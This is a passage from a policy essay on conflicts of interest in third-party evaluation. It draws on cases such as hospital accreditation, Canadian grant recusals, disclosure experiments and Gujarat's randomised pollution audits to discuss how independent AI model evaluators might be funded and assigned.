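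Comparing results would have been more informative than interviews. Someone with JCR's client list could have taken the 157 hospitals where state inspectors had found problems and compared how often the Joint Commission missed those problems at clients and at other hospitals. A much higher miss rate among clients would have been a serious warning. Comparing pass rates would not have worked, because good advice should help clients pass. The firewall prevented the Joint Commission from comparing miss rates itself, but an outsider such as GAO could have done so without telling inspectors who the clients were.

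#### What has changed since

In 2006 Medicare's administrators could not withdraw the Joint Commission's authority, because Congress had written it into law. A 2008 act ended that privilege, and since July 2010 the Joint Commission has needed the administrators' approval, as its competitors do. This gave an outside body the power to act if the firewall failed.

In February 2024 the administrators proposed going further by partly banning paid advice. Under the proposal, an accreditor and its affiliates could not sell advice to a hospital before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a repeat inspection or in response to a complaint. Accreditation usually lasts about three years, so an affiliate could still sell advice for about two years out of three. The ban would make it harder to sell last-minute help with an inspection, but the parent would still profit from advice sold at other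 times.

The 2006 firewall was probably good at stopping individual inspectors from favouring clients, but it did nothing about the Joint Commission's own interest in standards that hospitals needed help to meet. If another organisation owned JCR, that would deal with this interest, and hospitals could still buy JCR's advice. UL has a similar interest in standards that call for more testing.

### A failure of recusal in Canada

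Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a foundation that gave public money to companies developing clean technology, relied on its directors to declare any interest in an applicant and stay out of the vote. The Auditor General of Canada's *Sustainable Development Technology Canada* (2024) examined the records of every board and project committee meeting from March 2017 to December 2023. Directors had declared a conflict and properly withdrawn 96 times. In 90 other cases, connected to C$75.9 million of funding, the records showed breaches of the conflict policy.

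| Type of decision | Cases | Funding, in C$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Two votes on pandemic relief for all funded companies | 63 | 11.9 |
| Grants to particular projects | 27 | 64.0 |
| Total | 90 | 75.9 |

The relief votes account for most of the cases but less than a sixth of the money. Directors voted on payments to the whole portfolio at once, although they had earlier declared interests in some of the companies. They told the auditors they had received legal advice that they need not withdraw, and in about a third of the 63 cases they said the conflict had ended by then. The auditors thought the policy required recusal and that the foundation should have checked which conflicts still existed.

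The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, told a parliamentary committee that the blanket votes had also broken the foundation's agreement with the government, which required a decision on the merits of each project (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #127 for Public Accounts*). Voting on each company separately would have met that requirement and let a director with a conflict leave for one item and come back for the next.

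Of the 27 cases about particular projects, 25 involved directors and two involved an outside reviewer. Outside the relief votes, directors therefore withdrew when they should have in 96 of 121 cases, or about four in five. They disputed roughly half of the 25 failures, blaming mistakes in the minutes. If they were right, the rate was nearly nine in ten. However, the failures concerned some of the foundation's larger grants.

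#### Why recusal failed

The foundation had no register of directors' interests until 2022. It relied on directors to declare their conflicts before each meeting, and nobody checked these against their earlier declarations. A director who forgot an interest would receive the papers and vote as usual. The minutes were the only official record, and directors had approved the minutes that some of them later called wrong.

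The foundation also had weaker rules for directors than for employees. An employee could not invest in a funded company during a project or for five years afterwards. A director only had to avoid trading in the company's shares around the time of the funding decision, and directors had investments in seven funded companies. The law that created the foundation barred directors from profiting from its activities. Applying the employees' rule to directors would have prevented some of these conflicts, leaving fewer recusals that could be mishandled.

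A senior civil servant attended the board's meetings. The directors took his presence as a sign that the government approved of their decisions, but he did not see his role that way. His department knew about the 96 proper recusals but never asked whether there were other conflicts.

The Auditor General of Canada could not determine whether any decision would have been different if directors with conflicts had withdrawn. The audit found ten approved projects that did not qualify for funding. Two of them, with C$12 million of funding in total, involved recorded breaches of the conflict policy, and the other eight did not. Careless screening seems to have done more damage than conflicts of interest, although each makes the other harder to detect.

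According to a director's evidence on openparliament.ca, the foundation later adopted a new conflict code, with monthly reports to the board, and began preparing to move into the National Research Council, a government agency. The regular reports should help, because the old board had never required management to report on how it handled conflicts.

### What five climate standard setters do now

Recusal is still the usual remedy among standard setters. In *Governing Climate Credibility*, McGivern, Becker and colleagues (2026) reviewed five bodies whose standards shape how companies measure, reduce or report their effect on the climate. All five require members of their top board to declare conflicts and withdraw from decisions. Their policies deal mostly with individuals' interests and less with money or work that ties the whole organisation to a company.

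The IFRS Foundation, which runs the International Sustainability Standards Board, has the strictest rules. Full-time members of that board must give up all other employment and economic ties, and they may not arrange their next job while in office. For six months after leaving, chairs and vice-chairs must disclose any job offer to an ethics committee for review. The foundation can ask for this because it pays the members. A body that relies on volunteers, as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers did in the Hydrolevel case, would lose most of its committee under the same rules.

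The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes the most widely used rules for counting emissions, bars employees of any organisation that has given it money in the past three years from joining its standards board. Former employees of donors must wait two years. ISO has no specific rule about moving between jobs, but each country has one vote on a standard, which limits the influence of any one person. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which writes standards for companies' climate targets, was considering a 12-month cooling-off period. The reviewers found no financial penalties for breaking rules about job moves at any of the five organisations they examined.

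The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's rule bars donors' employees from joining the standards board but does not stop donors from drafting the board's papers. McGivern and colleagues cite a 2025 forest carbon proposal sent to the board that included a footnote written in the voice of the consultancy EY. They took this as evidence that organisations on the protocol's donor council were not separate from those controlling the information that reached the board. Standard setters that have rules on who may sit on a committee therefore also need rules on who may draft its papers.

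SBTi, a charity, also has a structural conflict because it writes standards and owns the subsidiary that checks companies' targets against them. The charity and the subsidiary have separate conflict policies, but these don't change the ownership. SBTi showed the reviewers its detailed policies but published only a shorter statement, so outsiders can't judge how well it manages the conflict.

The review recommends options besides recusal, such as letting a member join the discussion but not vote. This is reasonable for a minor interest, particularly when the member knows the subject best, but it is a poor remedy for someone who owns shares that the decision could affect, because a respected expert can sway a committee without voting. The review assessed policies, not the decisions made under them, so a body with excellent rules could still be ignoring them.

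### Signs that a firewall is failing

An outsider can rarely watch a firewall at work, but a failing one usually leaves traces in documents that a board, funder or regulator can ask to see:

- The two sides share an executive who can influence individual cases. Every organisation has one boss at the top, so the thing to look for on the organisation chart is how far down the shared managers go. A manager who assigns evaluators and also has a sales target is a much worse sign than a chief executive who oversees both departments.
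- The people who judge earn bonuses from the whole organisation's profits. If a tenth of an evaluator's pay depends on company profit, losing a large client affects the evaluator personally, whatever the policy on separate offices. The pay rules will show this more reliably than interviews.
- Both sides can see the same client list. Shared calendars, sales databases and computer folders can all give it away. An inspector who can open the consultants' folder knows who the clients are, even if nobody ever mentions them.
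- There is no record of refusals. In a busy organisation, someone will occasionally ask for information they should not have or propose work that the rules forbid. A log with no refusals over several years suggests that nobody is asking permission, or that nobody is saying no. The Joint Commission's hotline received three calls in its first ten months, none about a breach of the firewall, and only 6 of the 24 staff members whom GAO asked said they would use it to report one.
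- Required checks do not take place. The Joint Commission's missing audits were a clearer warning than anything in the interviews, because anybody could have noticed them by asking for the reports.
- The people who investigate a complaint are close to those they investigate. When the Canadian foundation received allegations of mismanagement in 2023, a committee of its board chose a law firm to look into them. The foundation's own outside lawyer belonged to the same firm.

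## Disclosing the ties that remain

An evaluator may need a developer's fee, and its best researcher may be married to one of the developer's engineers. When such a tie has to stay, the evaluator can at least disclose it. Disclosure is easy, which helps explain its popularity, but it protects people less than they tend to assume, and in some experiments it made advice worse. It does the most good when it leads someone to give up the tie or when it reaches someone with the power to act.

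### What a useful disclosure contains

A useful disclosure states who has the tie, what it is, how much it is worth and when it began. It also names the decision that the tie could affect and explains what the body did about it. Guidelines for medical researchers already ask for that explanation. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers reports of clinical trials, asks authors to describe any steps they took to stop conflicts from influencing the trial. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, which covers reviews of existing studies, gives the example of reviewers who did not let a colleague judge the quality of one of those studies because the colleague had written it.

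The invented evaluator in the earlier inventory, which is about to report on developer A's model, could write this:

> We receive support from organisations in the AI industry, and some of our staff may hold investments in AI companies. We manage all conflicts under our internal policy.

That may all be true, but it would fit almost any evaluator. A useful version would look more like this:

> This report judges whether developer A's new model is safe to release. Developer A has paid us $3 million a year since January 2025, which is 15% of our cash income, and gives us free use of its models, worth about $1 million a year. Neither depends on our findings. A foundation that keeps a fifth of its endowment in developer A's shares has given us $8 million a year since 2024. It did not see this report before publication. Since 2023 we have owned 2% of a start-up that sells to developer A. Our holding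 is worth about $4 million and we have not found a buyer, so a reviewer with no tie to developer A or the start-up checked our conclusions. Two of our lead evaluators each owned $500,000 of developer A's shares, and both sold them in March 2026, before we chose the tests. Our auditor compared these disclosures with developer A's record of its payments to us and with both evaluators' brokerage statements.

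Nobody could prove the vague disclosure wrong, but the longer one contains a dozen facts that A, the foundation or a former employee could contradict, so the evaluator has good reason to get them right.

The evaluator's board needs to know about any remaining ties before anyone accepts the money or chooses the tests, while it can still refuse. Readers need the information at the front of the report and in any press release, since many of them will read nothing else. In the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch AI named OpenAI only after the mathematicians had written their problems. An evaluation may take only a few weeks, so a yearly declaration form is too slow, and the evaluator should ask its staff again at the start of each evaluation.

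### Why a warning can make advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosure. In it, 147 students played either an adviser or a listener who had to guess the value of six jars of coins.

1. The adviser examined a jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value.
2. The listener received the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed. More accurate guesses earned the listener more money.
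3. In one group, advisers also earned more when the listener was accurate. In the other two groups they earned more when the listener guessed high, which gave them a conflict of interest.
4. In one of the two groups with a conflict, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the listener how the adviser was paid.

The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
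|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When people guessed the value of coins in a jar, advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $4 more if the listener knew about the conflict. Disclosure made listeners more sceptical, but the gap between the suggestion and their guess grew by only about $2.50. Their average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, largely by luck, because people tend to underestimate coins in a jar and the inflated advice pushed the average towards the true value. Individual guesses were more scattered and missed by 30% more than without disclosure.

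Cain and colleagues suggested that some of the advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate once the listener had been warned, and that some may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected listeners to apply. Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment with 261 participants. It avoided the problem with the jars by using the sale prices of four houses, which people judged fairly well. Disclosure raised the average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000, although the houses had sold for about $190,000. Listeners discounted the advice by about $14,000 more, too little to offset the increase, and earned about a third less. A later replication with house prices again found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but it found little or no effect on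 listeners, so the effect on advisers is better supported.

Clearer wording may not help listeners much either. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push them in a particular direction, and others read only a vague warning like those companies print. None of the warnings made a significant difference. A specific disclosure is probably useful mainly because somebody can check it and act on it, and much less because readers can correct for the bias themselves.

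Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter* reports that disclosed conflicts reduced readers' trust in economics papers by an average of 30%. But readers can't tell which of these papers deserve less trust, so a careful author with a conflict may lose as much trust as a biased one.

Disclosing a conflict in person creates a different difficulty. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes how people can trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it. According to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), people feel this pressure because they do not want to seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty, and it weakens when they can decide out of the adviser's sight. Someone reading an evaluator's report at home can already do that, but a committee member whose colleague has just declared some shares and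 then argued for a decision has to decide in front of that colleague. This is another reason to make the colleague leave before the discussion.

### Giving up the tie to avoid disclosing it

The advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not refuse the payment that created their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can refuse. Their advisers knew how many dots on a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of the grid.

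When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired as before. The average suggestion was 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 too high without it. The researchers then let new advisers choose between earning $5 if the listener's guess was within 10 dots of the truth and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% accepted a conflict by choosing the $10 scheme, but only 33% did when they knew the listener would see their choice. The share of listeners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

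A third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, produced a similar fall, from 39% to 16%. In another group, whose members could decide whether to disclose, about 24% accepted the conflict, and all 65 who refused it told the listener so.

Shares worth $500,000 are harder to give up than $10 in an experiment, but an evaluator also has far more reputation to lose than an anonymous participant. A lead evaluator may well prefer to sell the shares if told, before joining a project, that they will be disclosed on the first page of the report.

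Disclosure had less encouraging results for psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which doctors, insurers and drug regulators all use. Its publisher, the American Psychiatric Association, began publishing contributors' financial interests for the fifth edition, DSM-5. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that the new policy had not reduced those interests. Nearly 70% of the task force had ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the previous edition, according to the editorial *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012). Part of the rise could come from better records, since researchers could now read the contributors' own declarations. Contributors may also have felt little embarrassment about disclosing ties when most of their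 colleagues had them too.

### Telling someone who can act

Disclosure works better when the person who receives it can act on it. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, paired 101 advisers with 101 investors who had to predict a number between 1 and 100. Some investors could pay $1 to have a bad adviser fined $2.50. Without disclosure, the advice was off by an average of 20 points, whether or not fines were possible. With disclosure alone, it was off by 15, a difference that could have been due to chance. With both disclosure and fines, it was off by 10. Only 15% of the investors who knew about the conflict used the fine, so the threat of one seems to have been enough to improve the advice.

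Cain and Banker objected that this experiment made punishment unrealistically easy. The experimenters knew the right answer, so once an investor asked for a fine, any adviser who was more than 10 points off had to pay it. In medicine, bad advice often comes from unintentional bias in a doubtful case, and nobody can prove it. Church and Kuang had acknowledged this problem themselves. It applies equally to AI evaluation, where a wrong verdict on a model's safety may go undetected for years.

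A body can still punish something that is easy to prove, such as taking too much money. For example, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which writes the most widely used American guidelines on cancer treatment, bars members of its panels from receiving more than $20,000 a year from one company or $50,000 from all companies together. The limits cover consulting fees, speaking fees and shares, but not research grants, meals or travel. After outside researchers reported apparent breaches in 2016, the network restated its commitment to checking members' payments every year.

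In *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest policy*, Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2024) tracked members who seemed to be over the limits. In 2014 and 2015, members stayed on for at least another full year in 34 of 42 such cases. Between 2017 and 2020, they stayed in only 34 of 73. Members within the limits stayed about 89% of the time in both periods. The researchers could not see whether the network had asked anyone to resign, but it is hard to think of another reason for so sharp a change in one group. The network was less careful about new members. Of the 330 who joined after 2016, 18 had been over a limit in the year before.

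Public disclosure let outsiders find the breaches here, and the network had the power to remove people. Gold Standard, a climate standards body, relies on private enforcement alone. Its head of legal keeps a confidential register of interests and can exclude someone from a decision, appoint a replacement or consider ending a contract. These measures are much stronger than anything a reader could do, but outsiders cannot tell whether Gold Standard ever uses them.

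### Checking what people declare

People leave interests off disclosure forms because they forget them, misunderstand the form or decide that a payment is too small to matter. American medicine has an unusually good check on these omissions in Open Payments, a federal database of what makers of drugs and medical devices give to doctors, including meals, fees, research money and shares. The companies must report the payments, as *Trends in Research Payments From Industry to Dermatologists* explains, so the record does not depend on the doctors' memory or honesty.

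The APA did not publish its contributors' declarations for DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision of its manual, so *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, a 2024 BMJ study by Davis, Diianni and colleagues, used the Open Payments database. Of the 168 people who worked on the revision, 92 were doctors based in the United States, whom the database covers. Between 2016 and 2019, 55 of these doctors received payments totaling $14.2 million.

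The total makes the typical tie look larger than it was. About 71% of the money was for research, and one panel of 12 people accounted for $8.4 million, including $2.7 million for a single member, according to The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual's revision had pharma funding*. One doctor received less than $14. The $1.8 million that 19 members earned for speaking and similar services is probably more worrying, because doctors on a company's list of speakers help promote its products.

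"Undisclosed" in the study's title means the public could not see the declarations. The APA told The Hospitalist that all contributors had declared their income, that decision-makers could not have more than $5,000 from industry, and that a committee arranged extra review for text by anyone whose interests raised concern. The study shows how much outsiders would have missed if they had relied on the association, but it does not show that anyone lied on a form or that the money changed the manual.

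An internal check would have been easy. Brian Piper, one of the study's authors, said in *Ethics Concerns over Undisclosed Conflicts in Psychiatric Guidelines* that looking up a doctor takes less than two minutes, so all 92 would take about three hours. But according to Saririan and colleagues, the NCCN has said that incorrect or misleading database entries explain about half of the apparent breaches it finds, so a mismatch is a reason to question someone before taking any action.

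AI has no equivalent of Open Payments. An evaluator can build a small one by asking each developer to list everything it has paid the evaluator and its staff, and can then compare the lists with their declarations. The lists would not reveal shares bought on the open market, so the evaluator also needs brokerage statements.

### What five bodies disclose

| Body | What it discloses or collects | Who can see it |
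|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Donations of $70,000 or more, with sums; larger paid projects, without sums | Anyone |
| Transluce | Share of revenue from developers' employees | Anyone |
| American Psychiatric Association, for DSM-5-TR | Contributors' income and other interests | Its conflict of interest committee |
| Standards Australia | Relevant interests of people who write standards | Other committee members, according to a privacy notice |
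| Gold Standard | Interests of staff, contractors and organisations working for it | Its head of legal, a risk committee and others who need to know |

The two AI evaluators publish information about their own finances, while the other three bodies collect information about individuals and keep it mostly private. A good system needs both kinds of information. Staff have a fair claim to privacy, but an organisation can report a person's role and the approximate size of a holding without naming the person.

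Epoch AI does not have to disclose paid projects worth less than $30,000. That threshold is sensible for an organisation that received a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, but it applies to each project separately. A developer could commission four projects at $29,000 each, and Epoch AI would not have to disclose any of the $116,000. Applying the threshold to each client's total over a year would close this gap.

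The list also shows why a disclosure should use more than a few words to explain what a payment was for. Epoch AI records that it developed FrontierMath for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. It has published the terms elsewhere, but someone who read only the list would not learn that OpenAI owns the core problems and has most of the answers. Epoch AI could add this in one sentence.

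## Choosing who pays the evaluator and who assigns the work

A firm that hires its own evaluator both pays for the work and decides who gets it. Disclosure leaves both powers with the firm, but other reforms can remove one or both. The best evidence on removing both comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

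Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

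Working with the regulator, the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, which they picked at random. The other half kept the old system. The changes covered the audits for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
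3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Misreporting was worse for dust in chimney smoke, where auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit but repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at factories in the new one, so the reform changed how the same firms behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

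Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves it, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

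Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each change contributed because the factories received them together. They argued that the changes depended on one another. A factory could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen if there were no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency could still win an auditor work if assignment were not random. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay helped, but every factory in the new system started it at once, so none could serve as a comparison.

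### Changing only who assigns the work

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of assignment. Until December 2012, mayors in effect chose the outside auditors who check Italian municipalities' budgets. The government then began assigning auditors by random draw but did not change the rules on their pay or duties. Each municipality switched when its existing auditor's term ended, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare municipalities that switched early with those that switched later.

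After the switch, municipalities' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They achieved this mainly by collecting more property tax, without cutting spending. The effects were larger where an auditor had previously lived in the municipality and so was most likely to have a cosy relationship with the mayor.

Vannutelli's results suggest that taking away the choice of auditor can do a lot of good even without a change in pay. But the reform also brought in almost 14,000 new auditors and nearly ended reappointment, which 57% of auditors had previously received. Healthier budgets are only indirect evidence of more honest auditing, since nobody repeated the audits as the colleges did in Gujarat.

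The reform also proved hard to defend. In December 2019 large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### What would be different in AI

An engineering college could repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment and compare it with a legal limit. AI evaluations are harder to check because two evaluators may choose different tests, and there is no agreed level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. A fund could pay someone to repeat a particular test, but it would struggle to reward accuracy when nobody knows the right answer. Paying evaluators to agree with one another might only teach them to avoid unusual conclusions.

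The number of evaluators matters too. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and only a handful of companies build them, so an evaluator would soon work with the same developer again. Even an evaluator picked by lot might want to stay on good terms with a company that could later hire its staff.

The Gujarat regulator could also order a utility to cut off a factory's electricity, which gave the worst polluters a strong reason to respond to honest audits. A developer that receives a bad report may face only embarrassment. Better incentives for evaluators would still make reports more reliable, but someone also needs the power to act on those reports.

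### Existing ways to pay

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looks to other industries for ways to fund AI evaluation. The table compares several of its examples with the usual private contract and with METR, which relies on donations.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who receives the money | Who assigns or does the work |
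|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract, such as Anthropic's with Accenture | The firm under review | The evaluator | The firm chooses the evaluator |
| Skilled-person review of a UK financial firm | The firm under review | The reviewer | The regulator or the firm chooses the reviewer |
| US audit regulator (PCAOB) | Listed companies and stockbrokers, by law | The regulator | The regulator inspects auditors itself |
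| US drug user fees | Drug companies, by law | The FDA | The FDA reviews the drug itself |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers | The institute | Committees independent of the funders |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | A trust | Users appeal to a standing board |
| METR | Mostly donors | METR | METR, if the developer gives it access |

#### The firm pays

A private contract is quick to arrange, but it lets the developer choose a lenient evaluator. If one of five evaluators is known to be lenient, a developer can hire that one every time, whereas a random draw would pick it only about one time in five. The other four lose work unless they become lenient too. Standard and Poor's ratings similarly rose after it began charging the companies it rated. Another danger, as the low fees in Gujarat suggest, is that customers who don't want an accurate report have no reason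 to pay what one costs.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside "skilled person". The firm pays, and either the firm or the regulator chooses the reviewer. Having the regulator choose prevents the firm from shopping around for a lenient reviewer, at no cost to taxpayers. Because the regulator must first decide that a review is needed, this arrangement suits follow-up investigations better than routine tests before an AI model's release.

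#### The law makes an industry pay

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) can take legal action against a company that does not pay its fee. So many companies pay fees that no single company can threaten the regulator's income. The fees fund inspections of auditors, but companies still hire the auditors who check their accounts. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting money from an industry, but not for assigning evaluators.

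Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's review of their clinical trials. FDA staff do the reviewing, so companies can't choose their reviewers. A similar system for AI would need a government agency with enough experts to do the testing itself.

A levy on AI developers would be more exposed to pressure than either of these, because so few companies would pay it. If five developers paid equal amounts, each would supply 20% of the money. They couldn't lawfully withhold it, but they could all lobby the legislature for a lower levy.

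#### Government and industry share the cost

The Health Effects Institute studies how air pollution harms people. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers fund it jointly, and its research and review committees work independently of its funders and of each other. Joint funding makes it harder to accuse the institute of working for either side, but the institute needs both to keep funding it.

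The institute also has an easier task than an AI evaluator. A study of exhaust fumes affects every vehicle maker, so each company has less to lose from it than an AI developer has from a report on its own model.

#### A company funds a trust

Meta's Oversight Board hears users' appeals about content the company removes or leaves up. Meta initially committed $130 million over six years through a trust that it cannot revoke. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone ends one.

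Meta cannot take back money it has put in the trust, but it can refuse to add more, so the board becomes more vulnerable as the money runs out. A developer that funded its evaluator this way could reduce the problem by topping up the trust every year to keep several years' costs in reserve, but a trust with one donor would still depend on that donor in the long run.

### METR and its donors

METR has gone further than most evaluators in refusing money from the industry. It takes no payment from AI companies and cannot accept gifts made by their employees or at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*. METR recently tightened its rule on employee gifts. An earlier fundraising appeal for METR said it was open to them if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

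The old limit was much too high, since an evaluator that received 49% of its money from one developer's staff could hardly call itself independent of that developer. The new rule is stricter than the practice of Transluce, which accepts gifts from developers' staff. It also makes hiring harder for METR, which competes with these developers for researchers whose pay has risen steeply.

The earlier appeal also listed free use of AI companies' models among METR's conflicting incentives. A grant from a donor could let METR pay for public models instead. Epoch AI, for example, lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for its computing budget. A similar grant to METR could not buy early access to unreleased models, however.

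#### Who gave the $71 million

In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Elsewhere, METR names many of its supporters, including people from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute. It gives no amounts or dates for them, so readers cannot tell from the list who promised the $71 million.

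Some named funders pool money from other donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, of which about $17 million would go to METR. The Audacious Project gathers money from several donors, so the public cannot tell from its name whose money METR received.

As with Transluce, the size of the largest gift would show how much METR depends on any one donor. METR could publish that figure, as Epoch AI does, and say whether the donor owns shares in an AI developer.

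Funding evaluators through donations does not guarantee them access to models. METR can choose what to study, but it needs a developer's permission to study an unreleased model. A developer that disliked METR's last report could invite another evaluator next time, even if it had never paid METR. Donors can also lose interest, and Tech Policy Press called philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and too small for the work needed.

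### A pooled fund for AI evaluation

With a pooled fund, developers would no longer choose their evaluators or pay them directly. Under the July 2025 plan in Tech Policy Press, leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators and move them to another company after a set period. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

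The plan's weakness is that it relies on companies to volunteer. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the first members and provide the initial funding. A company that disliked its evaluations could presumably leave, and the others might not want to keep paying for a scheme that their competitor had left.

Kalkar and colleagues proposed a compulsory version in November 2026. They designed it for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the name in recent US laws and bills for approved outside bodies that check AI systems. It would work like this:

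1. A law makes AI companies pay in advance, with larger fees for companies that need more evaluation.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators qualify as IVOs. A separately governed fund administrator collects the fees, and neither the companies nor the IVOs have a say in running it.
3. IVOs bid for each job by submitting a plan of their tests. A committee checks their skills, security and conflicts of interest before comparing prices.
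4. The company can object that an IVO has a conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds. The administrator does not need to see the findings.
6. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and for investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto this work.

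This design keeps most of what seems to have worked in Gujarat, including the repeat checks. It replaces pay for accuracy with pay for following the approved plan, which is sensible while nobody can measure accuracy well. It also forbids paying an IVO more for finding more failures, since that would encourage exaggeration instead of leniency.

The committee is a weaker safeguard than Gujarat's random draw because companies can lobby committee members. A simple improvement would be for the committee to decide which bidders are good enough and then draw lots among them.

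The fund administrator would have its own governance but would still operate under the oversight body that approves IVOs. An IVO that offended the oversight body might fear losing both its approval and its work. Complete separation would be safer, but it would add another institution to a plan that already needs several new ones.

Kalkar and all three co-authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators would benefit from a compulsory fund. That is no reason to reject the design, but people the fund would not pay should set its budget. Kalkar and colleagues themselves want a publicly accountable body to approve the budget and fees.

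#### Cost

Five companies paying $10 million to $50 million each would raise $50 million to $250 million a year. That is a lot for evaluators but very little for the companies, since the fee is set at one dollar in every 2,000 of their capital spending on AI. A flat fee would be much harder on smaller developers, which is a good reason for a sliding scale.

In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. The same calculation for AI would require putting a price on harms that evaluations might prevent, and any figure would be little more than a guess.

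#### Delay

Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If choosing an evaluator took six weeks and testing took another four, the next model would be out before the report on the previous one. Developers and the public could both fairly complain about the delay.

The fund could avoid most of this delay by assigning an evaluator to a developer for two years at a time. At the current pace, one assignment would cover about 12 models. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than a year for complex work, where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business. The drawback is a closer relationship between evaluator and developer, so the fund should still send someone else to repeat a sample of the tests.

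#### Loss of expertise

An outside administrator might choose worse evaluators than a developer would, because the developer usually knows which ones understand its models. The Italian evidence is fairly reassuring. Among small municipalities, most of the improvement in finances came from those that drew auditors who had never worked for a municipality but had as much general accounting experience as the others. Larger municipalities could draw only auditors with municipal experience, and their finances improved too.

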